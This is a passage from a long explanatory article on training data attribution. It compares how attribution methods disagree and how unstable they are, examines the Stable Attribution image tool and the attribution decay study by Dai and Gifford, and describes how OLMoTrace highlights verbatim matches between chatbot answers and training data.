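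The methods also ranked different documents at the top. For the Olmo 3 model, raw gradients and BM25 shared at most one of their five closest training documents for any given document in the coding and fact-tracing data, and at most two in the maths data. BM25 often matched repeated prompt templates. Raw gradients sometimes grouped safety refusals with statements of the model's knowledge cutoff date, which have little in common except that neither solves a task.

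The study shows that the claim "the attribution method found this document" is incomplete without the name of the method. It does not show which method was right, because Schoenegger and Roth did not check the scores against retraining.

### Choosing the method that gives the wanted answer

Schoenegger and Roth warn that people acting in bad faith could "select an attribution strategy that aligns with their desired claims", even after other methods gave negative results. For example, a given irrelevant document has a 1 percent chance of reaching the top ten in a random ranking of 1,000 documents. With 12 unrelated rankings to choose from, its chance of reaching at least one top ten is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11 percent. The 12 methods in the study are partly related, which lowers this chance, but varying their settings raises it again.

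Someone can select a favorable result without acting in bad faith. They might try three tools and keep the list that looks most sensible, and the lawyer who receives that list will not know about the other two lists.

### Different questions behind the scores

Some methods disagree because they estimate different things, not because one is wrong. Word overlap and embeddings measure similarity, while influence functions try to estimate an effect of training. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) further distinguish between the effects of removing a document, slightly changing its weight, and replacing the whole mixture of training data. An estimate for one of these changes does not justify a conclusion about another.

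Repeating a calculation won't resolve a disagreement between methods. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) examines attribution for models that make predictions from tables of data. Across random seeds and checkpoints, influence-function rankings had a stability of 0.85 and TracIn rankings 0.80, where 1 would be perfect. Yet the two methods can disagree about which training tasks deserve a high score. A user who ran either method five times would see much the same list each time and might mistake that consistency for accuracy.

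Park and colleagues and Chang and colleagues both found this kind of disagreement in fact tracing, between passages that state a fact and passages that affect the model's answer. Schoenegger and Roth inspected an example from their own fact-tracing data in which two methods shared few documents. An embedding model picked three training documents with exactly the same answer as the test document, while the gradient method picked documents whose answers belonged to the same category. The gap may also depend on the kind of question. Matlin and colleagues cite tracing research in which support for factual knowledge looked more like memorisation and support for reasoning looked more like generalisation.

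### Curvature and settings

Two methods can estimate the same effect and still rank documents differently, because both must approximate the curvature of the loss. Suppose a model has two parameters and its output is equally sensitive to both. The gradient for article A is 3 on the first parameter and 0 on the second, and for article B it is 0 and 2. The loss has a curvature of 9 along the first parameter and 1 along the second. An influence function divides each part of the gradient by the curvature in that direction. Dividing by a curvature near zero would make the scores extremely large, so practical versions first add a constant λ to the curvature, which is known as regularisation or damping.

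| Treatment of curvature | Size of A's score | Size of B's score | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 3 | 2 | A |
| Included, λ = 0 | 0.33 | 2 | B |
| Included, λ = 1 | 0.30 | 1 | B |
| Included, λ = 21 | 0.10 | 0.09 | A |

Every row uses the same model and articles, but the top-ranked article changes. TracIn in effect ignores curvature, so it would rank A first. An influence function with little damping would rank B first. With heavy damping, λ outweighs the curvature and A ranks first again.

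Large models need further shortcuts. Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, prove that two of TRAK's shortcuts, the linear approximation and the random compression of gradients, can introduce substantial errors and change the exact ranking. They also prove that TRAK still separates examples with a large influence from examples with a small one, although compression narrows that separation. Their bounds suggest that cutting the gradients to a hundredth of their length shrinks the gap between related and unrelated examples about tenfold. The main proofs cover only models with fewer parameters than training examples, which excludes a case such as GPT-2 fine-tuned on a few thousand passages.

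Someone has to choose λ, the amount of compression and the checkpoint. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) varied these settings for several common methods and measured the LDS with 50 retrained models. For one version of the influence function, raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS. The settings also interact. TRAK did badly with long compressed gradients and a low λ, but the same long gradients gave better results once λ was high enough.

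The best settings did not carry over from one case to another. A checkpoint from the fifth pass through the data worked best for a classifier of handwritten digits but poorly for a classifier of photographs. Wang and colleagues point out that retraining normally takes too much computation for users to search for good settings. They offer a way to choose λ without retraining, but for most other settings users can only keep the default or guess.

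Another source of error is a wrong assumption about how the developer trained the model. Many methods that follow the course of training assume plain gradient descent, in which each step follows the current gradient. Most developers use AdamW, an optimiser that also uses earlier gradients and adjusts the step size for each parameter. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) derives a version for AdamW and compares both versions with the measured effect of skipping an example at one training step. For GPT-2, the correction raised the rank correlation from 0.37 to 0.73.

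The learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, also mattered. With the corrected method, the correlation for a small digit classifier was 0.79 at the lowest rate tested and 0.21 at the highest. Someone who downloads a finished model may not know which optimiser or learning rate was used to train it.

### Training twice on the same data

The comparisons so far apply different methods to the same model. The true influence of a training example can also change if a developer retrains the model on identical data. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) measured this variation in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*. They trained small classifiers on 150 handwritten digits or 500 photographs, starting from ten different sets of random parameters and keeping five checkpoints from each run. They then repeated the training with individual images left out and checked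 whether the effect of each omission could be distinguished from the random variation.

Their measure was the p-value, the probability of seeing an effect at least that large if the omission made no difference. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. Averaged over all pairs of training and test images, it was 0.331 for the digits and 0.692 for the photographs. These figures come from real retraining, so the same noise would affect even a perfect attribution method. When the starting parameters stayed fixed and only the order of the data varied, the averages fell to 0.025 and 0.487.

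One method Nguyen and colleagues tested, which compares only the directions of two gradients, had an average p-value of 0.003 on the digits. They call this overconfident because the method's scores hardly changed between runs, although the effect of removing the images did. None of the tested methods produced average scores that correlated with the average effect of removing an image. The scores did correlate with the effect of one extra training step on it, a much more local change. Pairs with a consistent influence were rare, and the researchers advised trusting attribution only for those. Their datasets were tiny, so the exact figures are weak evidence about large language models.

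Later work has confirmed the instability and questioned whether a single correct ranking exists. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a digit classifier twice, changing only the order of two images of the digit 1. One of the images got a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower score when it came later. Influence functions, TRAK and TracIn all selected inconsistent sets of influential images when the researchers shuffled the data.

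Panda and colleagues also describe a case where averaging over many runs does not settle which training example has more influence, because the answer depends on what the developer plans to do. Removing one harmful example always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. Removing another raises it by 1 point, but only in one run out of ten, so the average effect is the same. A developer who will retrain once should remove the first example, because the gain is certain, but one who will train many models and keep the best should remove the second.

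Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, reach a similar conclusion by treating every training run as a random draw. In a small regression task, removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most, so that point ranks first by average effect. Removing another moved the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run, so it ranks first when the ranking is based on the change in the whole spread of predictions.

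### MAGIC and the case for confidence

One way to avoid this problem is to ask only about the training run that took place. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) holds the starting parameters and the order of the data fixed, so any change in the output must come from the change in the data. It then calculates the exact rate at which the output would change with each example's weight.

The calculation works backwards through training, beginning with how sensitive the output is to the final parameters. For each training step, it loads the model's state before the update and the batch of examples used in that update. It then computes how much each example affected the output through that step, and how sensitive the output was to the state before the step. An example's score is the sum of its contributions. Storing every state would take too much space, so the software saves a few checkpoints and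 re-runs the updates between them, as *GUILD* (2026) explains.

To test MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1 percent of the training data and retrained. For an image classifier, MAGIC's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the real outcomes, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned on instructions, the correlation was 0.97, and existing methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes, which the LDS does not measure. Its accuracy declined when they removed more of the data, up to 20 percent, because it extrapolates in a straight line from the original training set.

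This is good evidence that the older methods' low scores do not reflect a basic limit on attribution. But the method needs a record of the entire training run, including the order of the batches and the optimiser's settings, which people who download a finished model usually lack. Even if the developer published everything, attributing each output would take three to five times as much computation as training the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) develops the approach for many outputs at once. Users who run MAGIC on their own fine-tuning get scores only for the fine-tuning data, not for the much larger pretraining data.

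Training must also be smooth, so that a small change in an example's weight does not change the result erratically. To test this over a long run, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained a model with 86 million parameters from scratch on web text and arithmetic for 30,518 steps. As the calculation went backwards through these steps, the numbers grew by 0.4 to 0.5 percent per step. At 0.4 percent, that compounds to a factor of about 10⁵³, far above the usual 32-bit number format's limit of about 10³⁸. Almost 45 percent of the scores came out as infinite or undefined. Limiting the growth produced finite scores for every block of text, but their LDS was only 0.22 in one run and 0.17 in another, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance.

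MAGIC did much better over short stretches. For a model with 152 million parameters, its LDS values were between 0.86 and 0.99 on four separate stretches of 100 steps. But when Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, batch size or optimiser and scored the same blocks of text again, the rank correlation between the old and new scores was at most 0.09. That may not matter in a dispute about one particular model, but anyone who used such a ranking to argue that a text is valuable for training in general would be relying on a result specific to one run.

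### Raising one's own score

All these disagreements can arise when nobody is trying to influence the result, but people have a reason to try once money or reputation depends on attribution. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) examines training in which several participants build a shared model while keeping their data private. Attribution can decide how much credit or payment each participant receives.

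In experiments, a single participant could substantially raise its own measured contribution by adding a small amount of artificial data. The model's accuracy stayed almost the same, so the other participants would not notice a problem from its performance. The artificial data also changed how credit was divided among the honest participants, and standard defences did not detect it. The result held across several datasets and ways of calculating contributions.

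This study scores participants rather than single documents, and each participant controls part of the training. A publisher whose articles a developer has collected from the web has less control over training, so the finding does not apply directly to that case. It does show that a high contribution score does not prove a useful contribution when the person who benefits from the score also supplied the data.

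### What a single ranked list hides

The lawyer who receives the programmer's list sees article titles in order, perhaps with a number beside each. The list doesn't show whether the top article ranked first under every method the programmer tried or only this one. A tool could report the uncertainty of each score, but an estimate based only on repeated runs of one method would leave out disagreement between methods.

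The choice of unit, such as documents or tokens, can also mislead. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues (2025) traced toxic outputs to training documents. Removing the top-scoring 10 percent of documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10 percent. The document scores mixed toxic passages with common function words and stray words in harmless text, so they didn't show that most of each document was irrelevant. When the researchers instead suppressed the relevant individual tokens during training, toxicity fell by a factor of four to ten.

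A list of top results also leaves out the bottom of the ranking. In Lee and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were 2.1 to 2.6 times as common among the most helpful 5 percent of texts as in the training data overall, and they were similarly overrepresented among the most harmful 5 percent. A reader who saw only the most helpful texts would probably conclude that this material helps the model, while a reader who saw only the most harmful ones could conclude the opposite.

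Worked examples and arithmetic facts had looked much alike in the ranking, but removing them had very different effects. When the researchers removed the worked examples and continued training, the model solved none of 200 test problems. It solved 126 without the arithmetic facts, and 148 after the researchers removed the same amount of text at random. Part of the worked examples' effect may come from their format, which matched the test.

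## Naming the images behind a generated picture

In February 2023 the software company Chroma offered a public website called Stable Attribution. A visitor uploaded a picture made with Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, and the site showed the training images that had supposedly gone into it. For illustrators who wanted to know whether an image generator had drawn on their work, this was much simpler than installing an attribution library and comparing several rankings, which few would do.

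### A similarity search presented as a list of contributors

The launch announcement, cited in *Interactive Visual Learning for Stable Diffusion* (2024), described a tool that "lets anyone find the human creators behind AI generated images". Chroma's page for a podcast episode about the launch, *Anton Teaches Packy AI Ep. 6* (2023), said the tool could identify the training images "which most contributed" to any Stable Diffusion picture. Which images contributed most is a question about influence, one of the four questions people bring to an attribution score.

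According to the site's explanation, preserved in a post titled *Stable Attribution* on an open-education forum, version 1 of the algorithm matched a generated picture with the most similar examples in the training data. The site's whole promise depended on its assertion that, because of how the model trains, "the most influential images are the most visually similar ones".

PC Gamer's *Put a name to the artwork behind AI art* adds that the site could search a copy of LAION, the public image collection used to train Stable Diffusion. It could not search DALL-E 2's training data, because OpenAI had not published it. FlowingData, a blog about data visualisation, also described the site as a search for the most similar training images.

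Chroma's explanation did not specify how the site measured similarity. A common choice at the time was CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. *EKILA* (2023), a paper on crediting the creators of training images, mentions that "emerging" attribution tools used it. CLIP can produce an embedding of each picture, and the search then looks for training images with embeddings similar to the generated picture's.

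The claim about influence has some basis. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. In training, software adds random noise to an image, and the model adjusts its parameters to get better at predicting the clean version. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes the noise a little at a time, usually guided by a text prompt. Training on a picture of a lighthouse in fog makes the model better at turning noise into foggy lighthouses. But so does training on every other picture of a lighthouse or of fog, and the training picture that most resembles the output may not have contributed the most.

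Nobody could check the assertion in 2023 because, according to *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text to Image Models* (2023), no method existed for finding the true set of training images that had influenced a generated picture. The paper also warns that CLIP, which was trained for a completely different task, may not suit attribution. In *EKILA*'s own test, crowd workers instead judged whether each generated picture and its supposed source looked similar, so a tool could pass without finding any image that had influenced the output.

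### How people read the results

The PC Gamer reporter generated a picture of a giant computer roaming the woods in search of parts to eat and uploaded it to the site, which returned a product banner, an image from a vocational school in Spain, a product photograph and many other images. The article said Stable Diffusion had "likely referenced" these images, but cautioned that resemblance is an imperfect guide to what went into a picture. A later update to the article called the tool "rocky".

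Analytics India Magazine's *Find the Real AI Artists with This Powerful New Tool* was less cautious. The writer uploaded a picture of stormtroopers eating ice cream in Central Park, described the results as "the source images used for creating it" and praised the tool for safeguarding artists' rights. The same article explains that the algorithm matches a picture with the most similar images in the dataset, so the writer knew roughly how the method worked and still read too much into the results. Science Times' *How Stable Attribution Creates AI-Generated Art, Determines Artist* (2023) wrongly describes the tool as an art generator.

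Some people were sceptical from the start. The forum post's author looked at an example with 15 suggested sources and recognised elements of some of them, but could not tell how Stable Diffusion had used them. The author asked, "Is this attribution or is it not?" The post links to a comment by the artist Mat Dryhurst and mentions speculation that the site was finding similar images rather than sources.

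These few articles show that some people read too much into the results, but not how common either reading was. The site's design probably encouraged the mistake. Visitors could submit a link to credit the creator of any image in the results, which makes sense only if that person contributed to the generated picture.

The tool's makers warned that the first version "isn't perfect", partly because training is noisy and the training data contain "a lot of errors and redundancy". According to PC Gamer, the tool's creator later added that it did not work as intended on pictures that no AI had generated, and that it had much room for improvement. These warnings are about accuracy, so a reader could accept all of them and still believe that the tool was measuring influence, but badly. The site later closed.

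### Removing an image exactly

The makers were confident that attribution was "not an impossible problem". Two computer scientists at MIT have since tested whether a generated picture has a single source to find. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, took a generated picture, removed one unit of training data and generated the picture again with the same prompt and the same random noise. A unit could be a single image, all the photographs of one person or all the works of one artist. They repeated this for every unit and recorded the largest change, which they call the counterfactual radius:

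$$\mathrm{CR}(y)=\max_i\; d(y,\,y_{-i})$$

Here y is the original picture, y₋ᵢ is the picture the model would have produced without unit i, and d measures how different two pictures are. If the radius is small, no single unit made much difference to the picture.

To avoid retraining a model for every unit, Dai and Gifford built models with components they could switch off. Each model is an ensemble of diffusion models trained separately on overlapping portions of the data. At every step of generation, the ensemble averages its components' predictions. To remove an image, they switch off every component trained on it.

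The difficulty is to do this without losing other images as well. Dai and Gifford solved it by assigning every unit a different combination of components, with the same number of components in each combination. Four components, for example, can accommodate six images:

| Image | Components trained on it |
|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 |
| B | 1 and 3 |
| C | 1 and 4 |
| D | 2 and 3 |
| E | 2 and 4 |
| F | 3 and 4 |

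Removing A means switching off components 1 and 2. Component 3 still covers B, D and F, and component 4 still covers C, E and F, so only A is lost. The number of units an ensemble can handle this way grows very quickly with the number of components. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024), an earlier version of the work, used 22 components for most ensembles, enough for up to 705,432 units.

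The removal is exact in that no remaining component was trained on the image. Influence functions and TRAK can only estimate the effect of such a removal. But the remaining model differs from one that a developer would have trained without the image, because it has fewer components, and fewer of them were trained on some of the other images. In the example, switching off components 1 and 2 to remove A also removes half of the components trained on B.

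Dai and Gifford therefore repeated the experiment with ordinary retraining. They trained 1,282 diffusion models on handwritten digits. They trained one model on a complete set of 256 images, another on a complete set of 1,024, and each of the other 1,280 on one of these sets with a single image left out. The radius was again smaller for the larger set.

The 2024 work more directly compared switching off components with retraining, using sets of 384 small images. For each generated picture, Dai and Gifford checked whether any of the eight most similar training images were also among the eight whose removal changed the picture most. They found at least one match for 272 of 1,024 pictures when they switched off components and for 283 when they retrained, compared with about 159 expected from random lists. The two procedures gave similar results. In both, similarity was some guide to influence,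 but for more than 70 percent of pictures the two lists had no images in common.

These checks used tiny images and small training sets. In a large ensemble, the components that weren't trained on an image could dilute the contribution of those that were, so a single large model might depend more on individual images than an ensemble does. The small retraining experiments can't rule this out.

### How influence shrinks as the training set grows

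For the main experiment, Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections, including digits, clothing, celebrity photographs and paintings. The ensembles generated pictures of about the same quality as ordinary diffusion models trained on the same data, although the results were blurrier for one small collection of artworks. The average radius fell as the training set grew, roughly following an inverse power law:

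$$\mathrm{CR}\approx c\,N^{-a}$$

N is the number of training images, and c and a are positive constants. Under such a law, multiplying the number of images by a fixed factor divides the radius by another fixed factor. If a were 0.25, for example, the radius would halve each time the number of images was multiplied by 16. The radius would keep shrinking without reaching zero.

Dai and Gifford call this decline attribution decay. The power law accounted for 85 percent of the variation between ensembles when they compared pictures pixel by pixel, and 59 percent when they used a version of CLIP to compare content. The rest of the variation reflects other differences between the ensembles. The decline was also faster for some collections than for others.

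The radius shrinks as the training set grows, and this is not fully explained by one image being a smaller share of 160,000 than of 256. The researchers divided a set of digits into 96 groups and always removed one whole group. As the training set grew from 256 to 8,192 images, the average group grew from about 3 images to about 85, yet the radius still shrank. It also shrank in models that followed text prompts, and when the researchers showed every image to the model the same number of times.

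Attribution decay also appeared when they removed whole people or whole artists. They used six ensembles to test people and two to test artists, so the evidence about artists is thinner. One artist ensemble was trained on 1,336 artworks and the other on 50,000 from a different collection, so the kind of art changed along with the amount.

A small radius still allows slight changes. To look for pictures that did not change at all, Dai and Gifford trained an ensemble on digits made only of black and white pixels. Of 3,731 generated pictures, 14 stayed exactly the same whichever training image the researchers removed. Completely unattributable pictures therefore exist, but they made up less than half a percent of this sample.

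### A tool that always names a source

Like the attribution libraries, a similarity search always returns a match, because every picture has a nearest neighbour in the collection. Unless its designers add a threshold, it cannot report that a picture has no identifiable source, although Dai and Gifford's results suggest that this would often be the right answer.

Larger collections make the problem harder to notice. Adding images to a collection can make the closest match to a given picture more similar to it, but never less. As training sets grow, the images in the results will therefore tend to look more convincing, even though each one tends to have less influence on the picture.

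Dai and Gifford measured how often attribution by similarity is wrong. They attributed each generated picture to the closest training image, removed that image's unit and generated the picture again. They reasoned that if the new picture was still closest to the removed image, the attribution must have been wrong, because the model could no longer have used that image. They also corrected for changes unrelated to the removal. For example, if the attribution stays the same for 60 percent of pictures after removing the named unit and for 80 percent after removing a random one, the false attribution rate is 0.6/0.8, or 75 percent. In two series of 62 ensembles, one trained on digits and the other on clothing, the rate rose almost steadily with the size of the training set.

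Two of their examples show the difference. A model trained on 1,336 artworks generated a picture whose closest match was *Man in Prayer*, a 15th-century painting by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Without Campin's works, the model produced a clearly different picture. Another model, trained on 50,000 artworks, generated a picture whose closest match was an 18th-century landscape by Thomas Jones. Removing all of Jones's works left the picture largely unchanged. Stable Attribution would have had no basis for presenting the two matches differently.

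More recent methods have a better basis than resemblance. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) starts with a slow method that estimates influence by making a model unlearn images, and trains a search system to imitate it. The system finds "highly influential" images for Stable Diffusion in a few seconds. But Dai and Gifford point out that researchers usually test attribution methods by removing large numbers of top-ranked images together. A website visitor would probably assume that the first image on the list would have mattered alone, but success on that test doesn't show this.

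Some demonstrations also still rely on the older assumption. *Reward Simulator*, an undated demo on Hugging Face, searches 10 million pictures for the closest matches to an image and calculates what their creators might earn. It lists as an assumption that its scores indicate influence.

### Two copies of the same photograph

Dai explains the word "unattributable" in *When AI art has no author* (2026), MIT's article about the study. If removing a piece of data leaves the output unchanged, that piece did not affect the output. If the same is true of every piece, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any one of them.

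Naming the images behind a generated picture can go wrong when, for example, the training data contain two identical copies of a photograph, A and B, and either copy is enough for the model to produce a recognisable version of it.

| Copies in the training data | Does the model produce the picture? |
|---|---|
| A and B | Yes |
| Only A | Yes |
| Only B | Yes |
| Neither | No |

If A and B are copies of the same photograph, removing only one of them changes nothing, because the other is still there. Neither copy counts as having affected the picture under Dai's first step. Yet removing both makes the picture disappear, so the photographer would rightly object to being told that the photograph had played no part.

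Philosophers call this overdetermination, a standard difficulty for theories that define a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened. Other definitions give a different answer. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing credit, is the average of what each copy contributes across every possible order of adding them. Whichever copy is added first makes the picture possible and the second adds nothing, so each gets half the credit. The two answers come from the same removal experiment and differ only in how they define responsibility.

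Dai's conclusion about "any one of them" is better supported than the first step of the argument. Someone forced to choose between A and B would have no reason to prefer either, but that doesn't show that the picture has no connection to the photograph. MIT's article overstates the case by describing the connection as having "disappeared".

The false attribution rate has the same weakness. If training image A is the closest match, but removing it leaves the picture unchanged because image B substitutes for it, the calculation counts A as a false attribution. Some of the errors that Dai and Gifford counted may therefore be correct matches to images with substitutes elsewhere in the data.

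Removing all of an artist's works answers part of the objection. If A and B are both among them, they disappear together, so the artist's own duplicates can't explain why the picture stays the same. Copies under other names would remain, along with imitations and works by painters of the same school. The test with 96 groups doesn't solve the problem of duplicates either, because the images were grouped at random, so two duplicates would have landed in the same group only about one time in 96.

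In *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, Yavuz (2026), a visual artist and columnist, asked Dai whether a model could still produce something like David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash* if all of Hockney's work were removed from the training data. Dai called such scenarios speculative but thought it possible if traces of the painting remained in the data, for example in parodies or in pictures that happen to include it.

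The researchers acknowledge this limit. The 2024 work states that it did not consider removing several sources in combination, and the 2026 paper allows that attribution to larger groups may still be possible. Dai and Gifford's explanation for attribution decay is a broader version of the duplicate case. They conjecture that large training sets contain the same visual features many times over, so other images can make up for the loss of any one. If they are right, deleting duplicates before training should make the remaining images easier to attribute, but they have not yet tested this.

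Yavuz asked whether the findings absolved AI companies of responsibility, and Dai answered that it was "trickier than that". Removing one artist's work may change almost nothing, but Dai said the model would not exist if every artist withdrew their work and the developer took out every piece of art.

### Pictures that models do copy

Image generators sometimes reproduce a training image almost exactly. Dai and Gifford cite earlier research in which commercial-scale models, trained on about a billion images, produced near-identical copies at a rate of around one in a million. Growcoot (2023) reported on one of these copies in *AI Image Generators Can Exactly Replicate Copyrighted Photos*. Researchers had used Stable Diffusion to recreate a portrait of Ann Graham Lotz. The copy was noisy and slightly distorted, but there was little doubt it was the same picture.

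Growcoot reports that the team tried 300,000 prompts and got an exact image 0.03 percent of the time, with a lower rate for Stable Diffusion. The percentage is a share of prompts, and researchers can generate many pictures from each prompt, so it isn't directly comparable to one in a million, though it looks far higher. Neither figure shows how often ordinary users get a copy. At one in a million, a generator that made 10 million pictures a day would produce about ten copies a day.

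A similarity search works well for these pictures because the original would probably be at the top of the results, and anyone could see that it matched. Dai and Gifford acknowledge that visual comparison can be effective when a model copies directly. But users of a tool like Stable Attribution can see either the original of a copied portrait or a vaguely similar product banner as the first result.

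Removing one image at a time may work worst on pictures that reproduce a training image. Researchers generally expect models to memorise fewer images when developers delete duplicates, which suggests that models memorise repeated images more easily. If the training data contains many copies of an image, removing one will hardly matter, as with a licence notice that occurs thousands of times. The counterfactual radius could therefore be close to zero for a picture that is plainly a reproduction.

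Dai and Gifford propose that a company could keep generating pictures until one has a small enough radius, and that the result would be "guaranteed to be unattributable". But the guarantee covers only one unit at a time. Unless a unit includes every copy of a photograph, a much-reposted portrait could pass the test, and the company would need a similarity search to catch it.

### How readers over-read the study

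The paper's title includes the word "often", but several headlines about the study left it out. Gizmodo began its headline with *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI* and went on to call this impossible. The article described the outputs as completely unattributable, even when they look exactly like an artist's work. The text of Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) was more careful, referring to "most" images from models with large training sets. It also gave the example of removing all of Picasso's work and still getting something like a Picasso, although the paper describes no such experiment.

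Coverage in other languages was similar. Europa Press's *Un hallazgo del MIT revela que ninguna obra o autor influye* (2026) stated that no single work or author influences an AI-generated image. Loupia's *Pourquoi il devient presque impossible de retrouver l'origine d'une image générée* (2026) called finding an image's origin "almost impossible" and presented the study as weakening evidence that artists were using in court.

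The experiments support much less than this. Dai and Gifford studied only diffusion models. They suspect that other types of model behave the same way, because the redundancy is in the data, but they haven't tested this, and MIT's article says the question is still open for large language models. Some commercial models are trained on a billion images, about 6,000 times as many as in Dai and Gifford's largest training set. The trend suggests that single images matter even less at that scale, but nobody has measured the radius there.

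In Kaptur's *Can AI images be traced back to their sources*, Paul Melcher, a specialist in image licensing, points out that removing one file from the training data does not remove the work, which survives in other reproductions, crops and descriptions. He argues that if a model produces a recognisable *Mona Lisa*, the information must have come from the training data.

But Melcher also goes beyond the evidence, concluding that the information about which images produced an output is "genuinely absent from a trained model". Dai and Gifford did not show this. In the duplicate case, removing either copy alone does not reveal the source, but removing both does. Finding the right combination among a billion images might be hopeless in practice, but that does not mean the information is absent.

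### Attribution as evidence of copying

An artist in a copyright dispute wants to know whether a resemblance came from copying. In MIT's article, James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, says attribution would be valuable to courts if it worked, because it would reliably separate copying from coincidence. He takes the study as a reason to think attribution "will fail for interesting models", and expects courts and technologists to need other ways to assess copying.

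The case of duplicate images supports this view. A company could remove an artist's picture from the training data, generate the disputed output again and show the court that nothing had changed. Dai told Yavuz that companies could use this as a defence. This would show that the output did not depend on that file, but the model might still have learned the picture from other copies.

It would also leave open the question of access. In US copyright cases, artists without direct proof of copying usually try to show that the defendant had access to their work and that the two works are substantially similar. Dai and Gifford suggest that unattributability "ostensibly" refutes access. But access means the opportunity to copy, and a developer who trained a model on a picture had that opportunity whether or not the picture affected a particular output. Yavuz notes that a company could still be liable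 for the training itself.

If Stable Attribution's index matched the data that Stable Diffusion trained on, an illustrator could take a result from the site to a lawyer, and it would show that their drawing was in the training data. The lawyer could judge by looking how closely the drawing resembled the generated picture. Both facts could help in court, even though the result would not show that the drawing contributed to the picture.

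## OLMoTrace: showing the public where a chatbot's words appear in its training data

Stable Attribution could show only that pictures looked alike. With some chatbots, the public can now check whether the words of an answer also appear in the training data. In April 2025 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, added OLMoTrace to the Ai2 Playground, its public website for trying out language models. A visitor asks a model a question and clicks "Show OLMoTrace" below the answer. Within seconds the site highlights some phrases in the answer, and a side panel shows training documents that contain them.

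Ai2 can offer this because it publishes the full training data of its OLMo models. The tool launched with three of these models. Ai2 kept it for the Olmo 3 models, released in November 2025, and now spells its name OlmoTrace. Ai2's website still linked to the Playground on November 30, 2026.

Of the four questions people want attribution to answer, a verbatim match helps most with the one about copying. OLMoTrace does not estimate whether a document influenced the answer or check whether it supports the answer. A visitor could easily assume both, and some of Ai2's descriptions encourage this.

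### How the tool chooses what to highlight

In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) divide the process into five steps. First, the software looks for the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training data. A stretch can't continue past a full stop or a line break, and it can't begin or end in the middle of a word. The software drops any match that lies entirely inside a longer one.

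For OLMo 2 32B, the largest of the three original models, this means searching 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens. Reading them all for every answer would take far too long, so a search engine called infini-gram sorts the data in advance. Its index is like an alphabetical list of every position in the training data, ordered by the text that starts there. Suppose the list contains only "the cat sat down", "the cat slept" and "the dog ran", and the answer contains "the cat sang". That phrase would belong just before "the cat sat down". One of the entries next to this spot always shares the longest possible beginning with the phrase, so the longest match here is "the cat". Each step of the search halves the remaining part of the list, so about 40 steps are enough to find the right spot among trillions. In a test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, finding the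 matches and retrieving the documents took 4.46 seconds on average.

Almost any short phrase occurs somewhere in trillions of tokens, so the second step discards most of the matches. The software keeps about one match for every 20 tokens in the answer, or 23 for an answer of 458 tokens. To favor long matches that contain rare words, it looks up how often each token in a match occurs in the training data, multiplies these frequencies and keeps the matches with the lowest products. For example, a phrase of four tokens that each make up one in 10,000 tokens of the data has a product of 10⁻¹⁶. A phrase of nine common tokens that each make up one in 100 has a lower product, 10⁻¹⁸, so the software would choose it first.

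*Going beyond open data* (Liu, 2025), Ai2's announcement of the tool, describes the highlighted phrases as "long and unique". But the tool calculates rarity as if each token appeared independently of the others, so a stock phrase that occurs in a million documents can count as rare if it has enough words. And because the number of matches kept depends on the length of the answer, even an answer made up entirely of stock phrases gets highlights.

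In the third step, the software retrieves up to ten documents for each match, chosen at random if there are more. In the fourth, it merges overlapping matches into one highlight, and Liu explains that sometimes no single document contains all the highlighted text. Suppose an answer says "the bridge opened in 1932 and closed after the war". One document might contain "the bridge opened in 1932 and", while another, about a factory, contains "in 1932 and closed after the war". The site could highlight the entire statement, although it appears in no document and might be false. A visitor would have to click on the highlight and read the documents to discover this.

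### What the colours measure

The fifth step ranks the documents and colours the highlights. OLMoTrace uses BM25, the keyword-search formula that Park and colleagues compared with TRAK, to score how well each document's wording matches the question and answer together. It sorts the scores into high, medium and low relevance, and gives more relevant documents a more saturated colour. Each highlighted phrase takes the colour of its most relevant document.

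A vivid highlight means that at least one document containing the phrase also shares other words with the conversation. BM25, the keyword score behind the colour, uses no information from inside the model. But a reader who sees one phrase in a strong colour and another in a faint one could conclude that the model relied heavily on one document and only slightly on the other. In Park and colleagues' experiment on facts, keyword relevance was a poor guide to influence.

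Descriptions of OLMoTrace contradict each other on which shade of highlight means higher relevance. Liu and colleagues write that brighter highlights mark more relevant documents and darker ones mark less relevant documents. *Look Inside an LLM with OLMoTrace*, a guide from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) Library, says that darker shades mean higher relevance.

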